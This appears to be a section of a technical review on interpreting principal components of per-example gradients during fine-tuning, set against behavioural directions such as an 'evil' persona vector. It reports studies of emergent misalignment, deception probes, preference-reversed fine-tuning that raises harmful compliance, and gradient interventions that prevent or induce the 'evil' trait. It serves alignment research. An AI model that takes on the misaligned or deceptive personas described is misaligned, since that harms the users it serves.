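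They explain this with the valley loss above. Suppose two training examples have losses $L + 100xy$ and $L - 100xy$, which average to $L$. SGD picks one at random for each step, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The weights soon fall to the valley floor, where $x$ is close to zero, but each step knocks them slightly up one wall or the other. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient of $L$ is (10, 0.5). The walls are so steep that a displacement of 0.01 turns the gradient almost entirely towards $x$. Most of each step undoes earlier random steps, and the small remainder moves the weights down the valley.

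The four objects from the table then look like this at (0.01, 0.5):

| Object | Value | Share along the steep axis |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example descent directions | (−60, −1.5) and (40, 0.5) | 99.95% |
| Descent direction of the full loss | (−10, −0.5) | 99.75% |
| Path over the next 20,000 steps | Slow movement along $y$ with jitter in $x$ | About 0.2% |
| Remaining weight change to the minimum | (−0.01, −0.5) | 0.04% |

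PCA on the per-example gradients would show that they lie almost entirely along one direction, PC1, but nearly all the movement still to come in training is at right angles to it. A researcher could see a sign of this problem in the PC1 scores, because the two examples push in opposite directions along PC1.

Dom-SGD can't change $y$ at all in this example, so the loss can never fall below 0.125, the part due to $y = 0.5$. It is less obvious why steps along $x$ fail to lower the rest. For a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a distance $c$ from the minimum and gradient noise of variance $\kappa^2$, one step changes the expected value of $c^2$ to $(1 - \eta\lambda)^2 c^2 + \eta^2 \kappa^2$. This is a decrease only if

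$$\eta < \frac{2\lambda c^2}{\lambda^2 c^2 + \kappa^2} .$$

Along $x$, the noise variance is 2,500 and the limit is 0.000077. Along $y$, the noise variance is 1 and the limit is 0.4. The learning rate of 0.0001 is above the limit for $x$ and below the limit for $y$, so a step along $x$ raises the expected loss and a step along $y$ lowers it.

Deng, Liao and colleagues, including Song, proved in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) that such an interval of step sizes exists for quadratic losses with many dimensions, provided that the dominant curvatures are much larger than the others. They also showed that while the alignment is low, a step smaller than a critical size tends to reduce it and a larger step tends to increase it. Once the alignment is very high, it tends to fall whatever the step size. With a constant step size and a distant starting point, the alignment therefore falls at first,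 then rises and settles at a high level. This explains the rebuttal's main finding without relying on any peculiarity of neural networks, but only for a loss with fixed curvature. The theorems also let the number of dominant directions grow in proportion to the total number of directions, whereas the networks in the experiments have ten or fewer dominant directions among many thousands.

Alignment with the dominant subspace can also arise without batch noise, as it does in full-batch gradient descent with a large learning rate. With learning rate $\eta$, a step along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the weights overshoot further each time if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In the MNIST network with a learning rate of 0.1, the largest curvature rose to about $2/\eta = 20$ and stayed there. The weights then oscillated along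 the high-curvature directions while movement in other directions reduced the loss. Restricting the steps to the dominant subspace stopped progress here as well.

Later experiments agree with the rebuttal. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts of the update separately after 4,000 steps. Rescaling the dominant part had little effect on training speed, while rescaling the other part had a marked effect. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same contrast when several machines trained copies of a network and periodically averaged them. Updates confined to the dominant subspace made the loss stall or diverge, while updates outside it closely matched normal training. But when *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the dominant part from the first step onward, training frequently diverged at larger learning rates,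 though it often reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD. Steps along the steep directions seem to keep the weights near the valley floor, even when they bring no lasting progress.

Fine-tuning usually uses Adam or AdamW instead of plain SGD, and these optimisers further weaken the link between gradient and movement. In the MNIST network, between 5% and 50% of the length of Adam's steps lay in the dominant subspace, and Adam restricted to that subspace also failed to lower the loss. Song and colleagues also calculated an effective learning rate for each subspace, defined as the movement against the gradient in that subspace divided by the size of the gradient there. For Adam with momentum on the transformer, this rate averaged 2.66 outside the dominant subspace and close to zero inside it.

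These results show that learning need not happen in the subspace where the gradient lies, but the leading component of a per-example gradient matrix may still be useful. The experiments removed high-curvature directions, which coincide with the leading gradient components in the valley example but need not in a language model. They also used small classifiers trained from scratch and mainly tracked the training loss. A fine-tuned model could acquire a trait through a direction that hardly affects how fast the loss falls.

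The results also don't show that networks need all their dimensions to learn. Song and colleagues mention work by Li and colleagues, who ran PCA on the weights from an ordinary training run and then trained an image network in the resulting 15-dimensional subspace without losing test accuracy. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) also trained a network in small subspaces, chosen by how a change in the starting weights affects the finished weights. Training worked almost as well as in the full space when it was restricted to subspaces of about 750 and 1,000 dimensions, where training strongly amplifies or shrinks such changes. It failed in the subspace the paper calls the "bulk", where training leaves such changes almost unaltered. This subspace is different from the one in Bulk-SGD, where training succeeded.

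### Gradients that cluster by class

In a classifier, gradients often concentrate because examples with the same label produce similar gradients. Suppose 1,000 gradients of unit length come from ten classes, with 100 examples in each. Every gradient has a component of length 0.6 along its class's own axis, and the rest is perpendicular to everything else. Ten principal components then have a share of 3.7% each, and the other 990 have 0.06% each. Each of the ten has about 57 times the share of any other component, but they reflect only the labels.

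Vardan Papyan's measurements, published in 2019 and 2020, traced the large Hessian eigenvalues of deep networks to this kind of class structure. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks*, proved a version of the result for a simple model. Each input is the mean of its class plus random noise, and a single-layer network learns to predict the class. For one example, the gradient for the weights of class $c$ is

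$$\nabla_{w_c} L = (p_c - y_c)\, x ,$$

where $x$ is the input, $p_c$ is the predicted probability of the class, and $y_c$ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise. Each gradient is therefore a multiple of the input, and the inputs cluster around the class means.

They studied the empirical Fisher matrix $G^\top G / N$, whose eigenvectors are the uncentred components. With weak enough noise and enough examples, its leading eigenvectors lie close to the span of the class means. So do the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian and, after a little training, the weights. Here the objects that differ in the valley example share one small subspace. This doesn't contradict the rebuttal, because in such a simple model the class means contain nearly everything the network has to learn.

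The proof also covers a two-layer network on a harder problem with four hidden classes, where SGD sometimes ends in a poor solution. In those runs, the weights still align with the leading eigenvectors, but there are fewer leading eigenvectors than when training succeeds. The gradients and the training path can therefore align even when the model fails to learn its task.

A fine-tuning set seldom has explicit classes, but it may have groups that act like them, such as medical questions and programming questions. To check whether such groups produce the leading components, a researcher can subtract each group's mean gradient from the gradients in that group and recompute the spectrum. If the leading components disappear, they came from the group means. Like ordinary centring, this also removes anything the group means have in common, so the researcher should compare them before dismissing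 a component as an effect of topic.

### Why the path of the weights looks one-dimensional

Another way to ask whether learning stays in a small subspace is to save the weights at regular intervals and run PCA on them. This often gives a dominant PC1, but so does a path with no preferred direction at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a walk in which every step is independent random noise. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, and the walk is long, the share of the variance explained by component $k$ is

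$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2} .$$

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula for these percentages.

The concentration arises because each position is the sum of all the steps before it. The positions after 900 and 1,000 steps share their first 900 steps, so their cosine, measured from the start of the walk, is about $\sqrt{0.9}$, or 0.95. The individual steps have nothing in common, so PCA on the 1,000 steps would give PC1 a share of only about 0.17%, by the Marchenko–Pastur formula for a single matrix of noise. The same walk therefore looks almost one-dimensional when the rows of the matrix are positions and almost evenly spread when they are steps.

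A random walk can also produce scores that look meaningful. Its scores on PC1 follow half a cosine wave over time, and its scores on PC2 follow a full one. Plotted against each other, they form a smooth parabola that resembles a model moving from one phase of training to another. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these patterns with the weights of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters. Each component's share of the variance generally matched that of a random walk, except that PC1's share was larger, especially near the end of training. They interpret this as a random walk with a large drift, in which the weights also move steadily in one direction.

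PCA of a path also tends to pick out different directions from PCA of gradients. The weights never move far along a steep direction because the gradient soon pushes them back, but they can keep drifting along a flat one, and after enough steps a few flat directions can dominate the path. Gradients are largest along steep directions, so their leading component can be perpendicular to that of the path, as in the valley example.

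*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) compares the path of training during grokking with a random walk. Grokking happens when a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. Xu trained small transformers on six modular arithmetic operations, four of which led to grokking. Xu saved the attention weights every 100 steps and ran PCA on their changes since the start of training, after subtracting the mean. In the runs that grokked, PC1 explained 68% to 83% of the variance.

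These figures were 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk null, so chance doesn't explain them. But a random walk alone would give about 61%, and PC1's share exceeds that by only 7 to 22 percentage points. Its share was also fairly high in control runs without weight decay, so a dominant PC1 isn't specific to models that go on to generalise.

Weight decay may account for some of the excess. The runs that grokked used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which together shrink every weight by 0.1% per step. Over 3,000 steps, about as long as addition took to grok, decay alone would reduce the initial weights to 5% of their size. This steady movement in one direction would occur whatever the training examples were. A random walk has no such drift, so a stricter null would add the known effect of decay to the random steps.

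Xu also restricted training to the leading directions of the path. From step 500 on, Xu kept the gradient's component in a 16-dimensional subspace and reduced the rest by a chosen fraction. When the rest was removed entirely, none of 12 runs grokked. Confining training to 16 random directions also prevented grokking. Reducing the rest by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps when the subspace came from the path. When the subspace was random, partial reductions changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps.

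The complete failure shows that these 16 directions weren't enough, even though the path had a dominant PC1. But the subspace contained only two directions for each attention matrix, so full confinement also removed the gradients of all the other weights, including the embeddings and the feed-forward layers. The difference between path and random directions is harder to interpret. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so reducing the gradient by 75% outside them shrinks nearly all of it equally, and AdamW largely cancels this uniform change. With path directions, the reduction also changes the balance among the attention weights. The delay may therefore come from overemphasizing the path directions relative to the others.

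### What a snapshot at step 0 can predict

Per-example gradients computed before training show how each example would move the parameters at the first step, and how widely the examples share those directions. Predicting later steps also requires knowing how quickly each component of the gradient shrinks. On a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the gradient component along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If training continues to the minimum, the total movement along that direction is the initial component of the negative gradient divided by $\lambda$.

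If full-batch gradient descent starts at (1, 1) in the valley, again with a learning rate of 0.0001, the first descent direction is (−1000, −1), and 99.9999% of its squared length lies along $x$. The push along $x$ falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 steps, while the push along $y$ takes about 46,000 steps to fall that far. The final weight change is (−1, −1). A snapshot at step 0 describes the first few dozen steps almost perfectly and identifies the direction that accounts for nearly all of the fall in the loss, from 500.5 to 0. But it almost entirely misses the $y$ direction, which accounts for half the squared length of the final change.

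How far this applies to fine-tuning depends on the length of the run and the learning rate. A short run may end before the initial push has faded, and the first-step calculation in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* kept some predictive value for hundreds of steps. But a push can also fade within a run. In Grant and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the push from the steering vector faded as the activations adjusted to it. New directions can also appear. In the networks Gur-Ari and colleagues trained from random weights, the gradient started mostly outside the top subspace but was soon mostly inside it. A pretrained model may change less abruptly, but gradients measured only at step 0 can't show whether it does.

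Recomputing the gradients on the same examples at several checkpoints can show whether the examples keep pushing the model the same way. At each checkpoint, the researcher measures how much of the gradients' squared length lies along the components from step 0, and whether the mean scores have kept their sign. If the share stays high and the signs stay the same, the examples are still pushing the same way. To find out whether the model actually moved that way, the researcher projects the finished model's change onto the original PC1, using the weight change for weight gradients and the change in activations at the same layer for activation gradients.

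## What it means for the leading component to match or miss a behavioural direction

Let $d$ be a behavioural direction, such as a persona vector, scaled to unit length. The alignment of component $k$ with it is their cosine, which for unit vectors is simply the inner product:

$$c_k = v_k \cdot d .$$

Both vectors must be in the same space, so in this section the rows of $G$ are activation descent directions at the same layer as $d$, unless the text names another vector. Each component is the sum of a part along $d$ and a part perpendicular to it,

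$$v_k = c_k \, d + \sqrt{1 - c_k^2} \; w ,$$

where $w$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $d$. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts are $c_k^2$ and $1 - c_k^2$, which add up to 1. The share of the component that lies along $d$ is therefore $c_k^2$. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the component, but a cosine of 0.2 to only 4%. The cosines that Grant and colleagues report between PC1 of their gradient differences and the "evil" vector, 0.254 for steering and 0.154 for inoculation prompts, correspond to 6.5% and 2.4%.

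### The share of all the pressure along a direction

The other components can also have a part along $d$. Example $i$ has the score $g_i \cdot d = \sum_k \sigma_k u_{ik} c_k$ along $d$. When we square these scores and add them up over the examples, the products of different components vanish because the $u_k$ are perpendicular. Dividing the remaining sum, $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 c_k^2$, by the total squared length gives

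$$\text{share}(d) = \sum_k f_k \, c_k^2 .$$

If a paper gives only the first two explained shares and PC1's cosine, they still set limits on this sum. The components are perpendicular and $d$ has unit length, so all the $c_k^2$ add up to at most 1, which leaves at most $1 - c_1^2$ for the components after PC1. None of those has an explained share above $f_2$, so

$$f_1 c_1^2 \;\le\; \text{share}(d) \;\le\; f_1 c_1^2 + f_2 (1 - c_1^2) .$$

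Suppose PC1 has a share of 60% and a cosine of 0.3 with $d$, and PC2 has a share of 10%. Then between 5.4% and 14.5% of the squared length lies along $d$. If PC2's share were 35%, the upper limit would be 37%. Even if PC1 is perpendicular to $d$, the share along $d$ can be as large as PC2's share, $f_2$.

A researcher who has the full matrix can calculate the share directly from the scores $g_i \cdot d$. The share has no sign, so the researcher must get the sign from the mean of the scores.

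### Four possible outcomes

| PC1 | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated and aligned | Much of the pressure lies along the behavioural direction | Which way the examples push, whether neutral data give the same component, and whether the push causes the behaviour |
| Concentrated but not aligned | The strongest pressure is along some other direction | Whether a smaller component teaches the behaviour, and whether $d$ represents it well |
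| Diffuse but aligned | No other direction has a much larger share than $d$, but most of the pressure lies elsewhere | How much of the average step lies along $d$ |
| Diffuse and not aligned | No single direction dominates, and PC1 gives no sign of the behaviour | Whether the average gradient has a component along $d$ |

A diffuse but aligned component can still dominate the average step, as the common component did in the earlier example with 200 gradients.

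A low cosine doesn't mean that the model will fail to learn the behaviour, either. Grant and colleagues' average cosine with "evil" was only 0.0122 without a defence, yet a model fine-tuned on the same data scored about 92 out of 100 for "evil". The changes that training produces can also have a low cosine with the direction for a behaviour the model learns. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with low-rank adapters. With a rank-1 adapter, the change in activations had a cosine of 0.17 with a direction for misaligned answers, so only about 3% of its squared length lay along that direction. But 10.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. At rank 64, the cosine was 0.05 and 1.3% of the answers were misaligned.

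### When two groups of examples push in different directions

Suppose half the examples have the descent direction $a$ and half have $b$, all of unit length, and the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is 0.2. Let $a$ be the direction of "evil" behaviour and $b$ the direction of a writing style. Without centring, the components are the eigenvectors of

$$\frac{1}{N} G^\top G = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a a^\top + b b^\top\big) .$$

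Multiplying this matrix by $a + b$ gives $0.6\,(a + b)$, and multiplying it by $a - b$ gives $0.4\,(a - b)$. PC1 therefore bisects the angle between $a$ and $b$, with a share of 60%. Since $\|a+b\|^2 = 2.4$, the cosine between PC1 and $a$ is $1.2/\sqrt{2.4}$, or 0.775. Centring subtracts the mean $(a+b)/2$ and leaves the deviations $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$, which lie on one line.

| Component | Share | Cosine with $a$ | Cosine with $b$ |
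|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred PC1 | 60% | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Uncentred PC2 | 40% | 0.632 | −0.632 |
| Centred PC1 | 100% | 0.632 | −0.632 |

Neither version of PC1 is the behaviour, although a researcher who compared either one with $a$ alone would report a strong match. The uncentred PC1 matches the style equally well, and the centred PC1 is the difference between the "evil" examples and the stylistic ones. The formula above gives a share along $a$ of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$, or 52%. The share along $b$ is also 52%, and the two add up to more than 100% because the directions overlap.

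On the two uncentred components, every example scores either (0.775, 0.632) or (0.775, −0.632). PCA can't return $a$ and $b$ themselves, because its components, unlike the directions in Rosser's method, must be perpendicular.

The result also depends on the proportion of each kind of example in the dataset. If 70% push along $a$ and 30% along $b$, the uncentred PC1 has a share of 72% and cosines of 0.991 with $a$ and 0.330 with $b$. PC1 now matches the behavioural direction $a$ almost perfectly, even though only the proportions have changed.

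Centred PC1 can be a good behavioural direction if the groups differ mainly in the behaviour. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, recorded the activations of Llama-3.2-3B as it played eight deceptive characters, seven honest ones and a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character, centred the averages and ran PCA on them. PC1 cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and it was also somewhat useful for detecting deception in five datasets not used in the PCA. They chose the characters to be honest or deceptive, so honesty was probably the largest difference between them. The examples in a fine-tuning set may differ more in topic or length than in the behaviour.

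A PC1 that separates training objectives needs to be interpreted with the same care. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, ran PCA on finished weight changes, with one vector for each fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The versions were trained on pairs of answers with the preferences reversed, so that they learned to favour the worse answer. Some trained on pairs about harmlessness and others on pairs about helpfulness. PC1 explained 20.6% of the variance and separated the two groups perfectly, and its scores were unrelated to the number of training steps. The results describe 18 versions, although the methods section gives 14; four older adapters probably account for the difference. If the variance were spread equally over the 17 components that 18 centred vectors allow, each would explain 5.9%, so PC1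 stands out, but the other components together explain most of the variance.

Paul's PC1, like the centred PC1 in the two-group example, describes a difference between two kinds of training and isn't necessarily a harmfulness direction. Versions trained on reversed harmlessness complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 15.3% for reversed helpfulness and 11.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Versions with the same objective also appear to have used the same 200 training examples and random seed, so PC1 may partly separate two sets of texts instead of two objectives.

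### Why a concentrated component may miss the behaviour

PC1 may miss the behavioural direction because the data mostly teach something else. Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on "evil" answers written entirely in capitals, and without a defence its answers to new questions were 99.4% uppercase. In a dataset like this, the pressure to write in capitals could well be stronger than the pressure towards "evil". A researcher can test for this by comparing PC1 with directions for style and format, or by rewriting the answers in ordinary type and recomputing the components.

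A noisy estimate of $d$ also lowers the cosine. If the estimate has a cosine of $r$ with the true direction, and its errors are unrelated to the gradients, the measured alignment is about $r$ times the true one. To find $r$, a researcher can split the responses into two halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine $\rho$ between them. The full set has half the noise variance of either half, which gives

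$$r^2 = \frac{2\rho}{1 + \rho} .$$

Even if the halves have a cosine of only 0.5, the measured cosine for a perfectly aligned PC1 would still be $r = 0.82$. Drake and Eberstadt's directions had a corrected reliability, $r^2$, of about 0.98, which makes $r$ about 0.99. Sampling noise is therefore rarely a good explanation for a cosine near zero.

Systematic errors are harder to detect, because they affect both halves of the data equally. When Grant and colleagues' "evil" recipe failed on Qwen3-4B, both halves would probably have produced the same direction for refusals. The direction also depends on the method used to estimate it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicting instructions, estimated a direction for one distinction in three standard ways. The mean absolute cosine between the difference of means and a covariance-adjusted version was 0.022.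 Logistic regression gave a third direction, with cosines of 0.069 and 0.296 to the other two. All three separated the classes cleanly, so PC1 could match one of them closely and miss the others.

The behaviour may also occupy several directions. Drake and Eberstadt examined Qwen2.5 models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme-sports advice. They computed a mean-difference direction for each dataset. The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57, but this fell to 0.04 after whitening, which corrects for uneven variance in the activations. The whitened cosine between the code and medical directions was 0.27, and the other pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Code directions from fine-tuning runs with different random seeds had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so variation between runs can't explain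 the low values.

Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code direction did not produce a similar reduction. This supports the conclusion that the two directions are distinct. Even if PC1 for the medical data matched the medical direction perfectly, its whitened cosine with the code direction would be only about 0.27. The evidence comes from a single model family, and each direction was estimated from only 38 to 177 misaligned answers.

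Comparing directions estimated from two halves of the data can't reveal that a behaviour has several directions. In the two-group example, two large random halves would both give the bisector of $a$ and $b$, so the cosine between the two estimates would be close to 1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the average cosine between each example's activation difference and the resulting vector. In the two-group example, this average would be 0.775. A value below 1 shows that one direction describes the examples imperfectly, although noise could also lower it.

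The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer, but searching all the layers makes a large cosine more likely to turn up by chance. If 28 layers gave independent random cosines in 3,584 dimensions, the largest would typically be about 0.038 in magnitude, more than twice the standard deviation of a single cosine. Control directions should therefore go through the same search.

Two vectors can have the same number of entries and still belong to different spaces. Paul compared the left singular vectors of the weight changes with activation directions that separated the two objectives, and found no cosine above 0.098. But Paul's adapters changed only query and value matrices, so the left singular vectors are directions in the outputs of those matrices, not in the residual stream. The low cosines are therefore weak evidence about whether training acted along the activation directions.

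### Reading a trait and pushing towards it

A behavioural direction can differ from the direction of the gradient even when it is well estimated and taken from the right layer. Suppose a model's tendency to show a trait is $w \cdot h$, a weighted sum of the entries of its activation $h$. The gradient that increases the trait points along $w$. But if the activations follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the difference between the mean activations for strong and weak expression of the trait points along $\Sigma w$. This is because entries that vary more also differ more between the two sets of activations.

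If two uncorrelated entries have variances of 100 and 1, and $w = (0.1, 1)$, the behavioural direction is $\Sigma w = (10, 1)$, whose cosine with $w$ is 0.20. Training pushes along $w$, the direction that increases the trait fastest, so only 4% of the push's squared length lies along the behavioural direction.

Experiments also show that detection and steering work best with different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a range of directions between the mean difference, which is $\Sigma w$ in the example, and a covariance-adjusted discriminant, which would be $w$. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detection was never the best for steering. The best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference, and the two optima were separate in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific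 Activation Steering* (2026) found that the mean difference suppressed tool use far more strongly than the direction that best detected it. In the linear example, the gradient matches the direction for detection, so a vector that steers well may be a poor one to compare with gradients.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) used gradient descent to learn steering vectors for codenames, such as "City 12345" for London. It compared the learned vectors with the difference between the average activations for the real concept and for the codename. Steering with this difference also worked well in early layers, but its cosine with the learned vector was very low. Vectors learned with different random seeds also had low cosines with each other. Many nearly unrelated directions can therefore have much the same effect, so a low cosine with one of them doesn't show that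 training is teaching something else.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, measured gradients that were concentrated but not aligned with a subspace where one might expect them to lie. For matrices that write to the residual stream, they compared the gradients at the outputs with the prediction subspace, the 50 directions that most strongly affect the model's next-token scores. In OLMo-2-1B on instruction-tuning data, 50 of 2,048 directions held 55% to 59% of the gradient variance, but their overlap with the prediction subspace was only 0.026 to 0.029, where chance is 0.024. The measure can detect alignment, since the overlap in Pythia-410M reached 0.242 early in pretraining, five times the chance level for that model.

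The total weight changes from post-training show a related difference between matrices that read from the residual stream and those that write to it. Ruscio and Thompson compared 14 post-trained models with their base models. In the query and key matrices, which read from the stream, the share of the change that lay in the 50 leading directions of their inputs was 2.08 times the chance level. In the matrices that write to the stream, the share that lay in the prediction subspace was only 1.10 times the chance level.

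They also built a subspace from the differences between the final-layer activations of the base and post-trained models. The share of the weight changes in this subspace was only 1.11 times the share expected by chance for reading matrices and 1.09 times for writing matrices. Weight changes can therefore alter activations along directions in which the weight changes themselves are barely concentrated. The comparison may understate the link between weight and activation changes, since it uses a final-layer subspace for matrices throughout the model.

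### How large a cosine has to be

The chance level of $1/\sqrt{D}$ for random directions in $D$ dimensions is too lenient for language models, whose activations and gradients vary much more in some directions than in others. Two vectors drawn independently from such a distribution with mean zero have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{\text{PR}}$, where PR is the participation ratio.

Cosines between concept vectors can vary far more than cosines between random directions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed 5,376-dimensional vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. The cosines between these vectors had a standard deviation of 0.281, about what random directions would give in 12 or 13 dimensions. Random directions in 5,376 dimensions would give 0.014. A cosine of 0.25 is therefore 18 standard deviations from zero when compared with random directions, but less than one when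 compared with the concept vectors. Part of the spread may come from related concepts, since most of the 500 belong to 20 semantic categories.

Comparison with random directions is also too weak a test for gradients. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared the first fine-tuning step with the direction in weight space that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers. For insecure code the cosine was 0.0192, thousands of times the value for a random direction (0.0000029). But it was higher still for ordinary chat data (0.0233) and for insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed (0.0316). A more informative control presented the same insecure code as teaching material. Without that framing, the code pushed about 7% more strongly towards misaligned answers, a small difference that a comparison with random directions could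 not have isolated.

Ruscio and Thompson's shuffling control shows how inputs can create agreement. During instruction tuning of Pythia-410M, the share of the query and key matrices' gradients that lay in the leading input directions was 7.6 times what chance would give. When they paired each token's backward signal with another token's input, the figure was 7.9. The agreement therefore came from the inputs and didn't depend on which error belonged to which token.

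A control should go through the same steps as the real measurement. A researcher can compare PC1's cosine with "evil" to its cosines with off-trait directions extracted in the same way, such as sentiment, which Drake and Eberstadt used as a control. For gradient differences caused by steering, the control also needs to include steering. When Grant and colleagues added a random vector as long as the "evil" one, the gradient shifted against the random vector even more than it had shifted against "evil". PC1 may therefore resemble any vector the researcher adds, so the appropriate baseline is PC1's cosine with a random vector after steering with that vector.

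Whitening rescales activations with $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ so that they vary equally in every direction. With variances of 100 and 1, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. When Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from a base model and an instruction-tuned model, whitening reduced the cosine from about 0.80 to 0.31, so a modest shared part remained.

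Gradients need the opposite rescaling. If the new activation is $h' = \Sigma^{-1/2} h$, a behavioural direction and a gradient become

$$d' = \Sigma^{-1/2} d, \qquad g' = \Sigma^{1/2} g .$$

Their inner product stays the same because the effect of a given activation change on the loss doesn't depend on the units. In the linear example, the gradient (0.1, 1) and the behavioural direction (10, 1) both become (1, 1), so their cosine rises from 0.20 to 1. Whitening can therefore reveal a match as well as remove one. The researcher must rescale all the gradients before running PCA, since the components depend on the units.

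If a behaviour has several directions, the comparison should use a subspace. For two $k$-dimensional subspaces whose perpendicular unit directions are the columns of $U$ and $V$, Ruscio and Thompson define the overlap as

$$\mathcal{O}(U, V) = \frac{\|U^\top V\|_F^2}{k} .$$

It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and averages $k/D$ for random ones. A researcher can compare PC1 with a subspace using $\|U^\top v_1\|^2$, the share of PC1 that lies inside the subspace. In the two-group example, this share is 100% for the plane spanned by $a$ and $b$.

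*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared persona and style subspaces by their overlap across topics. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The leading differences in its activations gave a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four topics. These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, or 657 times chance. Style subspaces overlapped more, at 0.801, so overlap across topics doesn't single out a persona.

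The eight-dimensional subspaces that summarise persona and style across topics overlapped by 0.182, compared with a chance level of 0.0016. A component that reflects only style would therefore have, on average, 18% of its squared length inside the persona subspace, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.43. A cosine of 0.4 between PC1 and a persona subspace could thus come from style alone, so a researcher needs to measure how much of PC1 lies in the style subspace before attributing the match to the persona.

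## Testing whether the direction matters by changing the gradient

To find out whether the push along a direction affects what the model learns, a researcher has to change that part of the gradient during training, because neither a large explained share nor a high cosine shows that it does.

Grant and colleagues did this with the "evil" persona vector. Let $g$ be the descent direction at one token and $v$ the persona vector at unit length, so that $s = g \cdot v$ is the component of $g$ along $v$. During back-propagation they replaced $g$ with one of three vectors:

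$$\begin{aligned} \text{remove:} \quad & \tilde g = g - s\,v \\ \text{force negative:} \quad & \tilde g = g - s\,v - |s|\,v \\ \text{force positive:} \quad & \tilde g = g - s\,v + |s|\,v \end{aligned}$$

Suppose $v$ is (1, 0). The descent direction (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) if its component along $v$ is removed, (−3, 4) if that component is forced negative, and (3, 4) if it is forced positive. The same operations turn (−2, 1) into (0, 1), (−2, 1) and (2, 1). Forcing a sign therefore changes only the tokens whose component has the other sign, and it never changes the vector's length. The researchers made the replacement at every token and at the output of all 28 layers, then let back-propagation continue to the weights. They did not change the forward pass, except in runs that also used one of the two defences.

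### What happened to the "evil" trait

Each run lasted one epoch, a single pass through 4,681 examples in 147 steps. The table gives each finished model's "evil" score out of 100.

| Defence | Direction | Gradient unchanged | Component removed | Forced negative | Forced positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Evil" | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| None | Random | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Steering | "Evil" | 23.6 | 43.2 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
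| Steering | Random | 23.6 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 27.8 |
| Prompts | "Evil" | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90.7 |
| Prompts | Random | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

Without a defence, the model became just as "evil" when its gradients had no component along the persona vector. But when that component was always negative, the model hardly learned the trait. Training that always pushes the same way along a direction can therefore control the outcome, even though the model can learn the trait without that direction.

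Forcing a positive sign can even create the trait. Training on normal answers leaves the model's score at 0.0, but forcing the sign raised it to 97.7. With steering, the same intervention never raised the score above 1.0 at any coherent checkpoint on normal answers, but it completely overrode steering on "evil" answers. The effect of forcing the sign therefore also depends on the data and on the model's state during training.

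The two defences differ in how much they rely on this component. Steering lowered the score by 66.4 points, from 90.0 to 23.6, and removing the component undid 19.6 points of that reduction, or about 30%. The random-direction runs moved the score by at most 7.4 points, so the 19.6-point change is probably more than variation between runs. Removing the component did not weaken the prompts' protection, but this was tested after one epoch, when the prompts held the score to 1.2. After three epochs they held it only to about 32, so the result may not apply to the later period when their protection weakens.

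### Why removal and forcing give such different results

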